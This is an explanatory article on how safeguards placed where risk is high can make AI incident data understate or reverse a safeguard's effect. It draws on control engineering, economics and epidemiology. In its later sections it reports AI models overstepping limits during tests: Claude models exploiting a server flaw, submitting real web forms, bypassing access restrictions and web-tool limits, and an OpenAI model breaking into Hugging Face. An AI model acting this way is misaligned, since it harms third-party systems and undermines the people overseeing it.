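# The thermostat effect in evaluating AI safety interventions

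## What the thermostat effect is

The thermostat effect occurs when a person or device adjusts an action to offset a disturbance, and the adjustment removes or reverses the correlation between the action and its outcome. The name comes from home heating. A thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and less on mild ones, so the rooms stay at about the same temperature. A record of fuel burned and room temperature then shows no relation between the two, even though the fuel keeps the house warm.

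Records of AI incidents can mislead in the same way. A safeguard is any measure used to reduce harm from an AI system, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, a human monitor or a restriction on who gets access. Developers and regulators have good reason to put the strongest safeguards where they expect the most harm. Anyone who later compares strongly and weakly protected systems may therefore find at least as much harm from the strongly protected ones, even if every safeguard worked.

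### Two deployments

Suppose a company runs one language model in two products, a writing assistant for office staff and a companion app with many users who are lonely or in distress. The company expects more harm in the companion app, so it gives that app 6 units of safeguard and the writing assistant 1, on some agreed scale of strength. Over the next quarter, the writing assistant produces 10 harmful events per million sessions and the companion app produces 40.

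An analyst who has only these four numbers draws a line through the two points and reports that each extra unit of safeguard goes with six more incidents per million sessions. The analyst can easily invent a mechanism (perhaps refusals push frustrated users towards riskier workarounds), and advises the company to remove the safeguards from the companion app.

The analyst cannot see how many incidents each product would have had without safeguards. Suppose the writing assistant would have had 20 per million sessions and the companion app 100, and each unit of safeguard prevents 10 in either product. The companion app's safeguards are then preventing 60 incidents per million sessions, and if the company took the advice, the rate would rise from 40 to 100. In symbols, Y = R − bS, where Y is the incident rate, R the underlying risk, S the strength of the safeguard and b the number of incidents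 that one unit of S prevents. The true b is 10, but the analyst's line implies a b of −6. If the company had given the companion app 9 units instead of 6, both products would have had 10 incidents per million sessions, and the analyst would have concluded that safeguards make no difference.

The incident rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, measured here in sessions. The underlying risk is the incident rate that would occur with no safeguard. It is counterfactual, meaning that it describes the result of a choice nobody made, so no log contains it. The assignment rule is the company's rule, written or informal, for deciding how strong a safeguard to deploy and where. In the example, the rule is roughly "more protection where we expect more harm", which misleads the analyst.

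Public data on AI incidents rarely come as rates. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites 149 documented incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and treats the increase as a sign that deployment is outpacing assurance. These raw counts aren't enough to show that. The annual count grew by 143% in two years, and if AI use grew by more than that, the rate of documented incidents fell. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that uses proxies for exposure to turn counts into rates. The model also corrects for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from surges in public attention.

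The choice of database also matters, because the two best-known ones count different things. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database includes both alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD's monitor counts only events that lead to harm as "incidents" and classes those that plausibly could as "hazards". A safeguard that turned harms into near harms would lower the OECD's incident count but might not change the AI Incident Database's total.

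### The driver on the hilly road

The terms used to describe the thermostat effect come from control engineering. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that keeps some measurable property of its environment at or near a set value despite other influences. This excludes a nail, which holds things in place but doesn't draw on a source of energy or work actively. The property that a control system holds steady is the controlled variable. The disturbance is whatever would move that variable if the system did nothing, and the controller is whoever or whatever adjusts the action in response.

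| | Heated room | Car on a hilly road | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | Room temperature | Speed | Incident rate (Y) |
| Disturbance | Outside temperature | Slope of the road | Underlying risk (R) |
| Action | Fuel burned | Pressure on the gas pedal | Strength of the safeguard (S) |
| Controller | Thermostat | Driver | Developer, regulator or automatic rule |

The car example comes from the economist Nick Rowe, who used it in a 2012 post on the blog Worthwhile Canadian Initiative. The American Prospect and Durusau (2012), in *…Milton Friedman's thermostat*, both reprinted a long extract. Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars and watches a skilled driver hold a constant speed over hills. The passenger sees the pedal and the road go up and down while the speedometer reading stays the same, and would naturally conclude that neither the pedal nor the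 hills affect the speed. In an earlier post, from 2010, Rowe told the story with a furnace and two econometricians. One decides that burning oil cools the air outdoors, the other that warm weather reduces the burning of oil. They agree that neither the oil burned nor the outdoor temperature affects the temperature indoors, so they switch the furnace off to save money.

The record is even more misleading when the driver is less skilled. A driver who underestimates the hills presses the pedal on every climb, but not far enough, and the car slows. The record then shows a correlation between pressing the pedal and losing speed. Similarly, the company with the companion app added 6 units of protection where the risk was high, when 9 would have levelled the two products. In Rowe's extreme case, the hill is so steep that the car slows even with the pedal to the floor. A developer is in the same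 position if it has turned on every available safeguard and incidents still rise.

The parable assumes that the pedal works, and critics have said that this assumes the conclusion, since the passenger would see the same steady speed if the pedal were disconnected and the road flat. But the parable does show that when somebody competent is in control, a lack of correlation is poor evidence that there is no effect.

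Rowe also doubted that better statistics would help the passenger. Regressing speed on both pedal and slope, to hold the slope constant, fails because under perfect control the pedal and slope move in exact step, so their effects can't be separated. Rowe thought watching a bad driver wouldn't help either, because the record would show only the driver's forecast errors. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), an exercise on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes a case where regression works. In its model, a householder measures the outdoor temperature every morning and sets the heating or cooling to cancel it, but misses the ideal setting by a small random amount each day. Given enough days, a regression of indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the setting gets both effects right.

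Which side is right depends on how the controller errs. Random slips move the action for reasons unrelated to the disturbance, and the regression needs this independent variation. A driver who presses too lightly on every hill, by the same proportion, provides none, because the pedal still tracks the slope exactly even though the speed varies. So Rowe is right about the consistently timid driver but too pessimistic about one who makes random mistakes. The hopeful answer also requires a measurement of the disturbance, such as a reading from an outdoor thermometer. In the AI case, that would be a measurement of the underlying risk, which the analyst with four numbers lacked.

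### Where the idea comes from

Rowe named the effect after the monetary economist Milton Friedman, and many people know it as "Milton Friedman's thermostat". Taylor (2001), in *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, records a conversation of May 2000 in which Friedman showed charts of money growth and national output. The two had moved together for decades, but after about 1992 they no longer did. Friedman remarked that it was as if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had installed a better thermostat, and he added a note explaining the remark while editing the transcript. In a heated room without a thermostat, fuel and room temperature rise and fall together. With a thermostat, the correlation between fuel and room temperature is zero, the correlation between fuel and outside temperature is negative, and the room temperature varies little. In the analogy, money is the fuel and output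 is the room temperature. The note already contains the statistical core of the effect, but Friedman used it to describe a success and drew no general lesson about how to read data. He also said he was baffled as to how the Fed had learned to do this, and he allowed that the stability of output might be a statistical artifact.

The better-known source is a newspaper column, *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003). Friedman turned from output to inflation and moved the date back to about 1985, after which the Fed looked like a "reasonably good though not perfect thermostat". The disturbance was velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. While velocity rose, from 1988 to 1997, the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell, it let money grow by 7.5% a year, and inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout both periods. The column praises the Fed's control of inflation.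 Rowe added the warning to people who infer causes from such records in 2010 and 2012.

Economists had heard a version of that warning long before. In the late 1960s, some of them began to regress national income directly on measures of government spending and the money supply, and to treat the coefficients as measures of each policy's power. Goldfeld and Blinder (1972), in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, examined what such a regression would show if the authorities had been adjusting both policies to steady the economy. They analysed a class of simple "reaction functions", equations that specify how far an authority changes its policy when income strays from target. They then simulated an economy resembling that of the United States from 1954 to 1966, using reaction functions they invented. When an authority stabilised income well, the regression typically showed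 its policy having a very small and statistically insignificant effect, while an ineffective authority's policy appeared powerful. Goldfeld and Blinder credited the underlying point to a 1963 study by John Kareken and Robert Solow.

A reaction function is another name for an assignment rule, and the same result applies to ranking safeguards by their record. If a developer retunes a classifier every week as threats change but has not changed an access restriction in years, a regression of incidents on the strength of both will tend to make the classifier look weaker than it is, even though it is the better managed of the two, because only its strength follows the risk. Goldfeld and Blinder noted that, in principle, an economist who knew how the authorities behaved could use the same regressions to compare the real strength of their policies. For safeguards, a record of when and why a developer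 changed each setting is therefore about as valuable as the incident log.

### The relation to confounding by indication

Medicine has a closely related problem called confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives three examples. Doctors tend to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkiller, to patients who are already prone to bleeding in the stomach and gut. Those patients bleed more often than others, so the drug can look like the cause. Doctors prescribe antidepressants more readily in severe depression, so the drugs can appear to cause suicidal thoughts. Many diabetics start insulin late in the disease, when their risk of a heart attack is already high, so insulin can appear to cause heart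 attacks. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* explains that in intensive care, the severity of a patient's illness often guides the choice of therapy, and severity alone can then produce a spurious link between therapy and outcome.

The company with two products is a simple case of this problem. It forecast the risk, set the safeguards once and left them alone, much as a doctor writes a single prescription. The thermostat effect needs a separate name because some controllers keep adjusting.

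But a controller usually keeps watching the results. When incidents rise, the developer tightens the safeguard, incidents fall, and the developer relaxes it again because users complain about refusals. The safeguard and the incident rate now affect each other. The same thing happens in medicine when treatment continues over time. Doctors treating HIV with zidovudine used a patient's count of CD4 immune cells to decide whether to give the drug, the drug changed the count, and the count was associated with survival. Epidemiologists call this time-dependent confounding.

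Feedback also changes how large the distortion is likely to be. With a single prescription, the treated patients' extra risk may be larger or smaller than the drug's benefit, and the two would cancel exactly only by luck. With a controller, cancellation doesn't depend on luck, because the developer keeps adjusting until the incident rate matches the rate it will tolerate.

Kennaway's simulations show how complete the cancellation can be. The simplest controller measures only the controlled variable and changes its output at a rate proportional to that variable's distance from the target. Kennaway ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds against a randomly drifting disturbance, and the controlled variable varied only about one twenty-third as much as the disturbance. Although the controller's output directly moved the controlled variable, the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation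 with the disturbance, which the controller could not observe, was −0.999.

These numbers matter because many methods for extracting causes from observational data assume Faithfulness, which is roughly the idea that a cause and its effect will show some correlation. Kennaway argues that a control system's function is to cancel disturbances, so exact cancellation is not the unlikely coincidence that defenders of Faithfulness usually take it to be. The zero correlation therefore persists when the system's settings change and as more data come in. A larger incident database would not help the analyst if a developer were controlling the incident rate that well.

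Few developers could control incidents that precisely. An organisation that reviews incidents once a month and needs weeks to change a classifier will correct late and by the wrong amount. Its data should look more like those of Rowe's timid driver than those of Kennaway's controller, with the heaviest safeguards in the places that have the most incidents.

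## Why the correlation disappears or changes sign

Incident records mislead by different amounts and in different directions depending on the rule for assigning safeguards. A controller might set safeguards from a forecast of the risk, from the incidents already in the log, or by tightening them until incidents fall to a level it accepts. A little algebra gives the size of the distortion under each rule.

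Take a large number of deployments that all obey Y = R − bS with the same b, and suppose an analyst fits a straight line to their incident rates and safeguard strengths. The slope of that line is the covariance of S and Y (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of S (how widely S spreads around its average). Replacing Y with R − bS gives

slope = Cov(S, R) / Var(S) − b

The −b at the end is the true effect of one more unit of safeguard. The other term is the bias, which equals the slope the analyst would get by regressing underlying risk on safeguard strength if that risk were observable. The bias is zero when strength is uncorrelated with underlying risk, and positive when developers protect their riskiest products most. Protection that is the same in every deployment changes neither term, so the formulas below omit it.

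### When the controller follows a forecast

The company with two products forecast the risk of each and set the safeguards to match. In symbols, S = kR + u. Here k is the strength the company adds for each extra incident it expects per million sessions, and u is the independent variation: a cautious engineer, a delayed release, a customer whose contract demands a particular filter. If R has variance σ² and u has variance τ², then Cov(S, R) = kσ² and Var(S) = k²σ² + τ², so

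slope = kσ² / (k²σ² + τ²) − b

Without independent variation, this reduces to 1/k − b. A deployment with one more unit of safeguard strength then has 1/k more underlying risk, but the extra unit lowers risk by b, so the analyst observes the net difference.

The sign therefore depends on how k compares with 1/b, the response that offsets the risk exactly. The table below keeps the numbers from the earlier example (b = 10, underlying risks of 100 and 20, one unit of safeguard on the writing assistant) and varies only the companion app's protection.

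| Strength, companion app | k | Incidents, companion app | Incidents, writing assistant | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.025 | 70 | 10 | +30 |
| 6 | 0.0625 | 40 | 10 | +6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1125 | 0 | 10 | −1.1 |

The true slope is −10 in every row. When the response is too weak to offset the risk, the safeguard looks harmful, and the weaker the response, the more harmful it looks. In the third row, it looks useless. The estimated slope turns negative only when the company overshoots, leaving its riskiest product with fewer incidents than its safest, and even then it understates the effect. The bottom row is the limit because incident rates can't fall below zero. In that row, the safeguards on the companion app have prevented every incident, but the regression estimate is still only about a ninth of their true effect.

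Variation in S that is independent of risk moves the slope towards the true effect, but a large amount is needed. Let p be the share of the variance in S that comes from the risk, so that 1 − p is the share that comes from u. The slope is then p/k − b. For a company with many products and the k of the second row, that is 16p − 10. The slope has the correct sign only if p is below 62.5%, so more than 37.5% of the variance in S must be independent of risk. For the slope to be within 10% of the true effect, that share must be about 94%. An analyst may well have enough independent variation to tell that a safeguard helps but far too little to estimate the size of its effect.

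For given σ and τ, the bias is largest when k = τ/σ, where it equals σ/(2τ). It is small when the developer barely responds to risk and when it responds very strongly. If τ is larger than σ/(2b), the slope is negative for any k. In the example, the two underlying risks have a standard deviation of 40, so independent variation with a standard deviation above 2 units would rule out a reversed sign.

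Only some forecasting mistakes create independent variation in safeguards. Random noise in the company's risk estimates does, like the driver's random slips. But if the estimates miss part of the risk, the missed part doesn't affect the safeguards, and the slope stays at 1/k − b. A careful forecaster with incomplete information can therefore make many errors without giving the analyst any independent variation to use.

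Under this rule, someone who knows k can correct the bias without an experiment by subtracting the slope from 1/k to get b. In the second row, 1/k is 16 and the slope is 6, so b is 10. This requires that the company recorded its forecasts in the same units as its incident rates, and that the forecasts were right on average across the range of risk.

### When the controller follows incidents

Many developers have no usable forecast and respond to what has already gone wrong. They give more protection to the products with more incidents: S = kY + u. Strength now depends on incidents while incidents depend on strength, so the two equations have to be solved together:

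S = (kR + u) / (1 + kb)

Y = (R − bu) / (1 + kb)

Both lines have the same denominator, which cancels when the analyst divides the covariance by the variance. The result is

slope = (kσ² − bτ²) / (k²σ² + τ²)

Without independent variation, the slope is 1/k, which does not depend on b. If the developer always sets S to k times Y, every deployment lies on the line Y = S/k, so a regression gives that line however well or badly the safeguard works. The next table uses the same two underlying risks and a developer that adds one unit of safeguard for every ten incidents per million sessions, so k = 0.1.

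| True b | Incidents, companion app | Strength, companion app | Incidents, writing assistant | Strength, writing assistant | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (each unit causes 5 incidents) | 200 | 20 | 40 | 4 | +10 |
| 0 (no effect) | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 | +10 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 | +10 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | +10 |

The regression gives ten incidents per unit for all four safeguards, even though they range from harmful to excellent, because it recovers only the inverse of the developer's rule. Subtracting the bias no longer works either, because an analyst who gets k from the developer learns only what they could already work out from the regression.

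Control engineers call this problem closed-loop identification, the task of estimating how a machine responds to its input while a controller is choosing that input. They often have to use closed-loop data because switching the controller off would be dangerous or expensive. Probably the most common reason for having such data, given in Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), is that someone collected them during normal operation. AI incident logs are also closed-loop data collected during normal operation.

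*Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) surveyed an already fast-growing literature. One of its examples is the engineering version of the table above. An engineer who correlates a machine's input with its output while feedback is running gets the inverse of the feedback rule. In another example, the machine's output depends partly on its own previous value and partly on the input, and the input is always a fixed multiple of the output. Infinitely many combinations of the two effects then fit the records equally well, and knowing the multiple doesn't help choose between them.

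*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a metal-casting company's continuous caster, in which a valve controls the height of molten metal in a mould. To control that height better, the company fitted models to data from normal operation and designed a new controller around them. The new controller worked very poorly because the fitted models had mostly captured the negative inverse of the old controller (negative because engineers usually define a controller as pushing against the error). A test signal was then added to the valve, and an estimate that used only the test frequencies came close to the theoretical model of the caster, even though it discarded most of the data.

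Goodwin and colleagues also explain what happens between the extremes. When outside variation in the input dominates, the engineer recovers the machine. When disturbances dominate, the engineer recovers the controller, and in mixed cases the estimate falls somewhere between the two. The slope under the incident-following rule has exactly this form. With p again standing for the share of the variance in S that comes from the risk,

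slope = p × (1/k) + (1 − p) × (−b)

This is a weighted average of the developer's rule and the safeguard's true effect. With k = 0.1 and b = 10, it is 20p − 10. An analyst would find no relation if exactly half of the variation in strength came from the risk, and the safeguard would look harmful if more than half did.

The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the same limit for models fitted in a different way: as noise grows relative to outside excitation, the estimate approaches the controller's negative inverse. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, a lecture course at Linköping, gives a general formula that applies separately to each frequency of a signal. The slope above is its simplest case. (The slide has a minus sign in the denominator where the course's own equations for the loop lead to a plus.)

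Some methods still work on data collected under feedback. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), by Forssell and Ljung, brings the usual approaches into one framework built on prediction-error methods, which choose the model that best predicts each new reading from earlier ones. According to Enqvist, these methods work on feedback data if the input varies enough and the model is flexible enough to describe both the machine and the disturbances. The course illustrates the second condition with 10,000 readings from a machine under feedback. A model with the correct structure for the machine gave a biased answer until a suitable description of the disturbances was added, which made the answer accurate.

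These methods rely on a delay somewhere in the loop. Suppose a developer sets June's safeguards based on May's incidents. If June's underlying risk were independent of May's, June's safeguards would be unrelated to June's risk, and an ordinary regression would return −b. But risk usually carries over, since an attack technique that circulated in May will mostly still work in June. The analyst therefore needs an accurate model of how the underlying risk changes from month to month, which is hard to check because nobody observes that risk directly.

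A change in the rule can also help. Gustavsson and colleagues note that switching between two feedback settings is enough to identify the machine in their example. Suppose the developer in the table doubles k to 0.2 while b is 10. The companion app's strength rises from 5 to about 6.7 and its incidents fall from 50 to about 33, or ten fewer incidents for each added unit of strength. This calculation assumes that the underlying risk stayed the same across the switch. That assumption is least safe just after something has gone wrong, which is when developers tend to become more responsive.

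Good control also reduces the independent variation in safeguards. If an engineer adds a unit of safeguard for unrelated reasons, incidents fall, and the developer's rule then removes part of that unit. By the formula for S, only 1/(1 + kb) of it remains. Even an analyst who can observe u separately, and uses only that variation, gets a standard error that grows in proportion to 1 + kb. At kb = 9, the analyst would need about a hundred times as much data as with no feedback for the same precision. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) derives the general version for three standard estimators, and describes poor accuracy where control is good as a known result.

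### When the controller aims at a target

If a developer sets strength in proportion to incidents, with no independent variation, then Y = R/(1 + kb), so a product with five times the underlying risk still has five times the incidents, however large k is. The response reduces the absolute difference in incidents but can't eliminate it, because the riskier product gets extra protection only while it has more incidents.

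The Watt governor, one of the most famous control devices, regulates a steam engine by letting in less steam as the engine speeds up. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the engine's speed still depends weakly on its workload, although textbooks often describe the governor as holding the speed constant. The governor's kind of feedback can't hold a system at a precise set point. Controllers that do so have a different causal structure.

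The controller in the Kennaway simulation described earlier is one of these. For a developer with a tolerated incident rate Y*, its rule would be

rate of change of S = g × (Y − Y*)

The constant g determines how quickly the developer reacts. The safeguard's strength stops changing only when Y = Y*, which happens when S = (R − Y*)/b. Strength then follows the underlying risk closely, while the incident rate stays almost flat.

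In the simulation the action adds to the outcome, whereas a safeguard subtracts from it, so the correlation of −0.999 between action and disturbance corresponds to +0.999 between safeguard strength and underlying risk. The simulated controller could easily keep up with the disturbance, because it needed about a hundredth of a second to settle after a sudden change and the disturbance took about a second to change appreciably.

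Effective control explains why the outcome hardly moved, but it doesn't fully explain why the small remaining movements were uncorrelated with the action. Kennaway proves that if a smoothly varying quantity ends a period at the level where it began, its correlation with its own rate of change over that period is exactly zero. The quantity must come down through each level as often as it went up, so rises and falls cancel. Under the target rule, the excess of incidents over the target is the rate of change of S divided by g, so strength and incidents are uncorrelated over any period in which strength ends where it began.

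The size of b matters to this argument only in keeping S within bounds. If the safeguard did nothing and the underlying risk stayed above the target, the developer would keep tightening until it ran out of safeguards, like Rowe's driver with the pedal to the floor.

Real developers review incidents at intervals, which leaves a small correlation whose sign depends on how each setting is dated. Suppose the developer adds g(Y − Y*) to the strength at the end of each month. Once the system has settled into a regular pattern of variation, the covariance between a month's incidents and the strength in force during that month is −(g/2)Var(Y). The covariance between a month's incidents and the strength chosen at the end of that month is +(g/2)Var(Y). Two analysts with the same log could therefore report opposite signs if one matches each setting to the month it was in force and the other to the month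 whose incidents prompted it.

### Faithfulness and larger samples

Faithfulness is the assumption that a correlation, including one measured with other variables held fixed, is zero only when the causal diagram and the Markov condition force it to be. The Markov condition is a companion assumption that Kennaway sums up as "no correlation without causation".

The case for Faithfulness is that exact cancellation should be extremely rare. Underlying risk affects incidents both directly and through the safeguards it prompts. These two effects cancel only if they are exactly equal in size, and if their sizes are drawn from any reasonable range, the chance of that is zero.

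This argument is fair for a developer that follows a forecast, because the slope vanishes only at k = 1/b and any other k leaves some correlation. But a developer that aims at a target doesn't need to match g to b, or even know b. If it doubles or halves g, or switches to a safeguard that works twice as well, S will still move until incidents reach Y*. A causal-discovery program that assumes Faithfulness would infer from the resulting records that safeguards don't affect incidents.

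Keeping a longer record or measuring more often doesn't remove the problem. Kennaway's run had a million time steps, but the disturbance changed slowly, so neighbouring readings were nearly identical. Correlations between unrelated series of this kind had a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.001 for a million independent readings. Kennaway therefore treated any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. Switching an incident log from monthly to hourly counts produces several hundred times as many rows, but if the underlying risk drifts over months, most of the new rows add very little information about it.

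The simulated controller's actions correlated almost perfectly with the disturbance, even though it had no information about the disturbance. This can mislead an analyst with a good measure of the underlying risk, who would see safeguards follow the risk almost exactly and naturally infer that the developer had been forecasting it. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed beside a room thermostat. The furnace burns less and the rest of the room cools, so someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a sensor that lets the furnace detect the candle. A perfect forecaster with k = 1/b and a developer that only watches its incident count produce the same records, in which safeguard strength follows risk and incidents stay flat.

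This pattern can at least reveal the presence of a control system. In a test that Kennaway describes as established, an observer changes something that should clearly move a variable. If the variable stays put while something else shifts to compensate, a control system is probably responsible. A new jailbreak that spread widely without any rise in incidents would also suggest control, particularly if the developer's refusal rate jumped that week. The next step is to measure the risk and adjust for it, but the measurement has to be very accurate. In another of the simulations, a measurement that captured 90% of the disturbance's variance left most of the problem in place.

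Changes in the target are more useful. Kennaway repeated the simulation with a target that wandered as much as the disturbance did, and independently of it. The correlation between action and outcome rose from about zero to 0.718. In the notation used here, if the developer's tolerance Y* varies for reasons unrelated to risk, the slope becomes

slope = −b × Var(Y*) / (Var(Y*) + σ²)

If the variances are equal, the analyst recovers half of the true effect, with the right sign. A developer that tolerates more incidents in one product than in another because commercial pressure differs between them therefore provides some evidence that a developer with a single fixed target would not. However, the formula no longer holds if the developer accepts more incidents in the products where safety is hardest to achieve, because its tolerance then rises with the underlying risk.

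### The same argument about economic growth

Economists face the same difficulty when they regress economic growth on a policy across many countries, which has been their standard way to judge whether the policy works. In *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012), Dani Rodrik argues that such a regression "tells us nothing about the effectiveness of policy" when governments choose their policies systematically to serve economic or political objectives. For example, if governments subsidise investment most heavily where growth would otherwise be slowest, heavy subsidies can coincide with slow growth even if every subsidy raises growth.

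Rodrik applies the argument to motives as well. Economists had used these regressions to judge whether governments intervene for good or harmful ends, and he holds that the regressions can't settle that question either. The same problem arises with AI. A developer with heavy safeguards and many incidents could be working hard to protect its most dangerous products, or it could be installing useless filters after every scandal to placate the press. The rows for b = 40 and b = 0 in the table for the incident-following developer represent these two cases, and both rows have the same slope.

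If a developer follows its incident count without exception, the correlation gives no information about b. But if it follows a forecast, the slope is 1/k − b, so a company that recorded its forecasts could work out b.

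## How AI safeguards come to be placed where risk is high

AI companies describe their rules for assigning safeguards in safety policies, launch announcements and incident reports. Each rule resembles one of the three in the algebra above (following a forecast, following incidents or aiming at a target), although companies often combine them. The table lists the most common rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Delay | Closest formula | Effect on a simple comparison |
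|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Tests of a new model | None, if the tests come before launch | Forecast | The best-protected models look the most dangerous |
| Response to incidents | Harm, a near miss or a lawsuit | Hours to months | Incidents | The slope mostly reflects how the company reacts |
| Classifier | Content of a request | Almost none | Forecast, request by request | Flagged requests look worse than the rest |
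| Account restriction | A user's earlier requests | Until someone spots a pattern | Incidents, account by account | Restricted accounts look worse than the rest |
| Protection for minors | Age, or a parent's choice | Varies | Rough forecast | Could go either way |

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised to use stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before May 2025 it released every model under a standard called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The stricter ASL-3 standard adds stronger security against theft of the model, and classifiers that check its inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information.

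Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy requires the higher standard unless a model is clearly below the threshold. The report adds that preparations began while the company's latest model still didn't need them. Anthropic therefore prepared the safeguards based on a forecast and had them ready at launch.

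This is the forecast rule with strength rising in steps. Comparing Opus 4 with earlier models means comparing a more capable, better-protected model with less capable, less protected ones, so the bias is upward. Caution adds a little independent variation, because if Opus 4 was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, it had more protection than its true risk called for. Anthropic also said that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Removing them would change S while the model stayed the same, which would make a cleaner comparison than one between models.

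Incident data would probably not help with either comparison. The ASL-3 deployment measures target help with long, complete weapons projects, and Anthropic says they do not aim to stop someone extracting a single commonly available fact. Attacks resulting from such projects are so rare that the observed rate would probably be zero with or without ASL-3. A count of all harmful events would mostly include harms that these measures were never meant to prevent.

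OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. High capability is the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability is the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model must meet the same requirement during development.

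That wording describes a target, since safeguards have to increase until the remaining risk is tolerable. But OpenAI has to judge the remaining risk before release, so it must rely on its own estimate of how well the safeguards work. Suppose a developer believes that one unit of safeguard prevents c incidents, when it really prevents b. To reach a tolerated rate Y*, the developer sets S = (R − Y*)/c. This is a forecast rule with k = 1/c, so without independent variation

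slope = c − b

The slope is zero if the developer is right about how many incidents each unit of safeguards prevents, and if it overestimates that number, the slope is positive and equals the overestimate. The company with the companion app had a k of 0.0625 and a slope of +6, so it behaved as though each unit prevented 16 incidents when the true number was 10.

OpenAI applied the Critical rule in August 2026 to an unreleased model called Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. A model meets that definition if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Within about a day, OpenAI was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and had extended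 monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. This gave the model with the highest estimated risk the closest monitoring, which can increase the number of incidents recorded.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 appears to offer a better comparison, because the company released one underlying model in two forms. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers without the cybersecurity safeguards.

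Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities but different users. Underlying risk depends on who uses a model as well as on what it can do, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, to organisations it had reason to trust. If the public includes more would-be attackers than those organisations do, Fable 5 could have more misuse per session than Mythos 5 even if its classifiers stop most attempts.

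Developers sometimes do the opposite and remove safeguards where risk is high. To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests, with their cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. Anthropic notes that these tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they favour persistence and working around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. Cov(S, R) is negative here, so comparing these tests with ordinary customer use would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

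### Responses to incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is the incident-following rule with a very large k. Its speed depends on how quickly incidents are detected, and undetected incidents trigger no response.

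The suspension of evaluation sessions on the live web also removes the exposure, so there is no new incident rate to compare with the earlier one. Incidents in such sessions must fall to zero, but this doesn't show whether a milder measure, such as a monitor that blocks form submissions, would have been enough.

After the July incidents, Anthropic changed several things at once before it resumed testing. It added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them before they run, and it moved high-risk tests into more strongly isolated environments. It also called for prompts that state what the model may and may not access. If incidents then became rarer, nobody could tell from the log how much of the improvement came from each change.

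OpenAI responded to an incident and a forecast in the same month. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Separately, its conclusion about Astra led it to monitor all use of that model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the rule for assigning safeguards was changing too.

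The algebra extends to a developer that follows both. Let k be its response to forecast risk and m its response to incidents, so that S = kR + mY + u. Solving this together with Y = R − bS gives, without independent variation,

slope = (1 − kb) / (k + m)

With b = 10, k = 0.0625 and m = 0.1, the slope is about +2.3. The forecast response alone would give +6 and the incident response alone +10. Adding a response to incidents brings the slope closer to zero but can't change its sign, which depends only on whether the forecast response is strong enough to offset the risk. Unlike following incidents alone, the mixed rule also lets an analyst who knows both k and m work out b.

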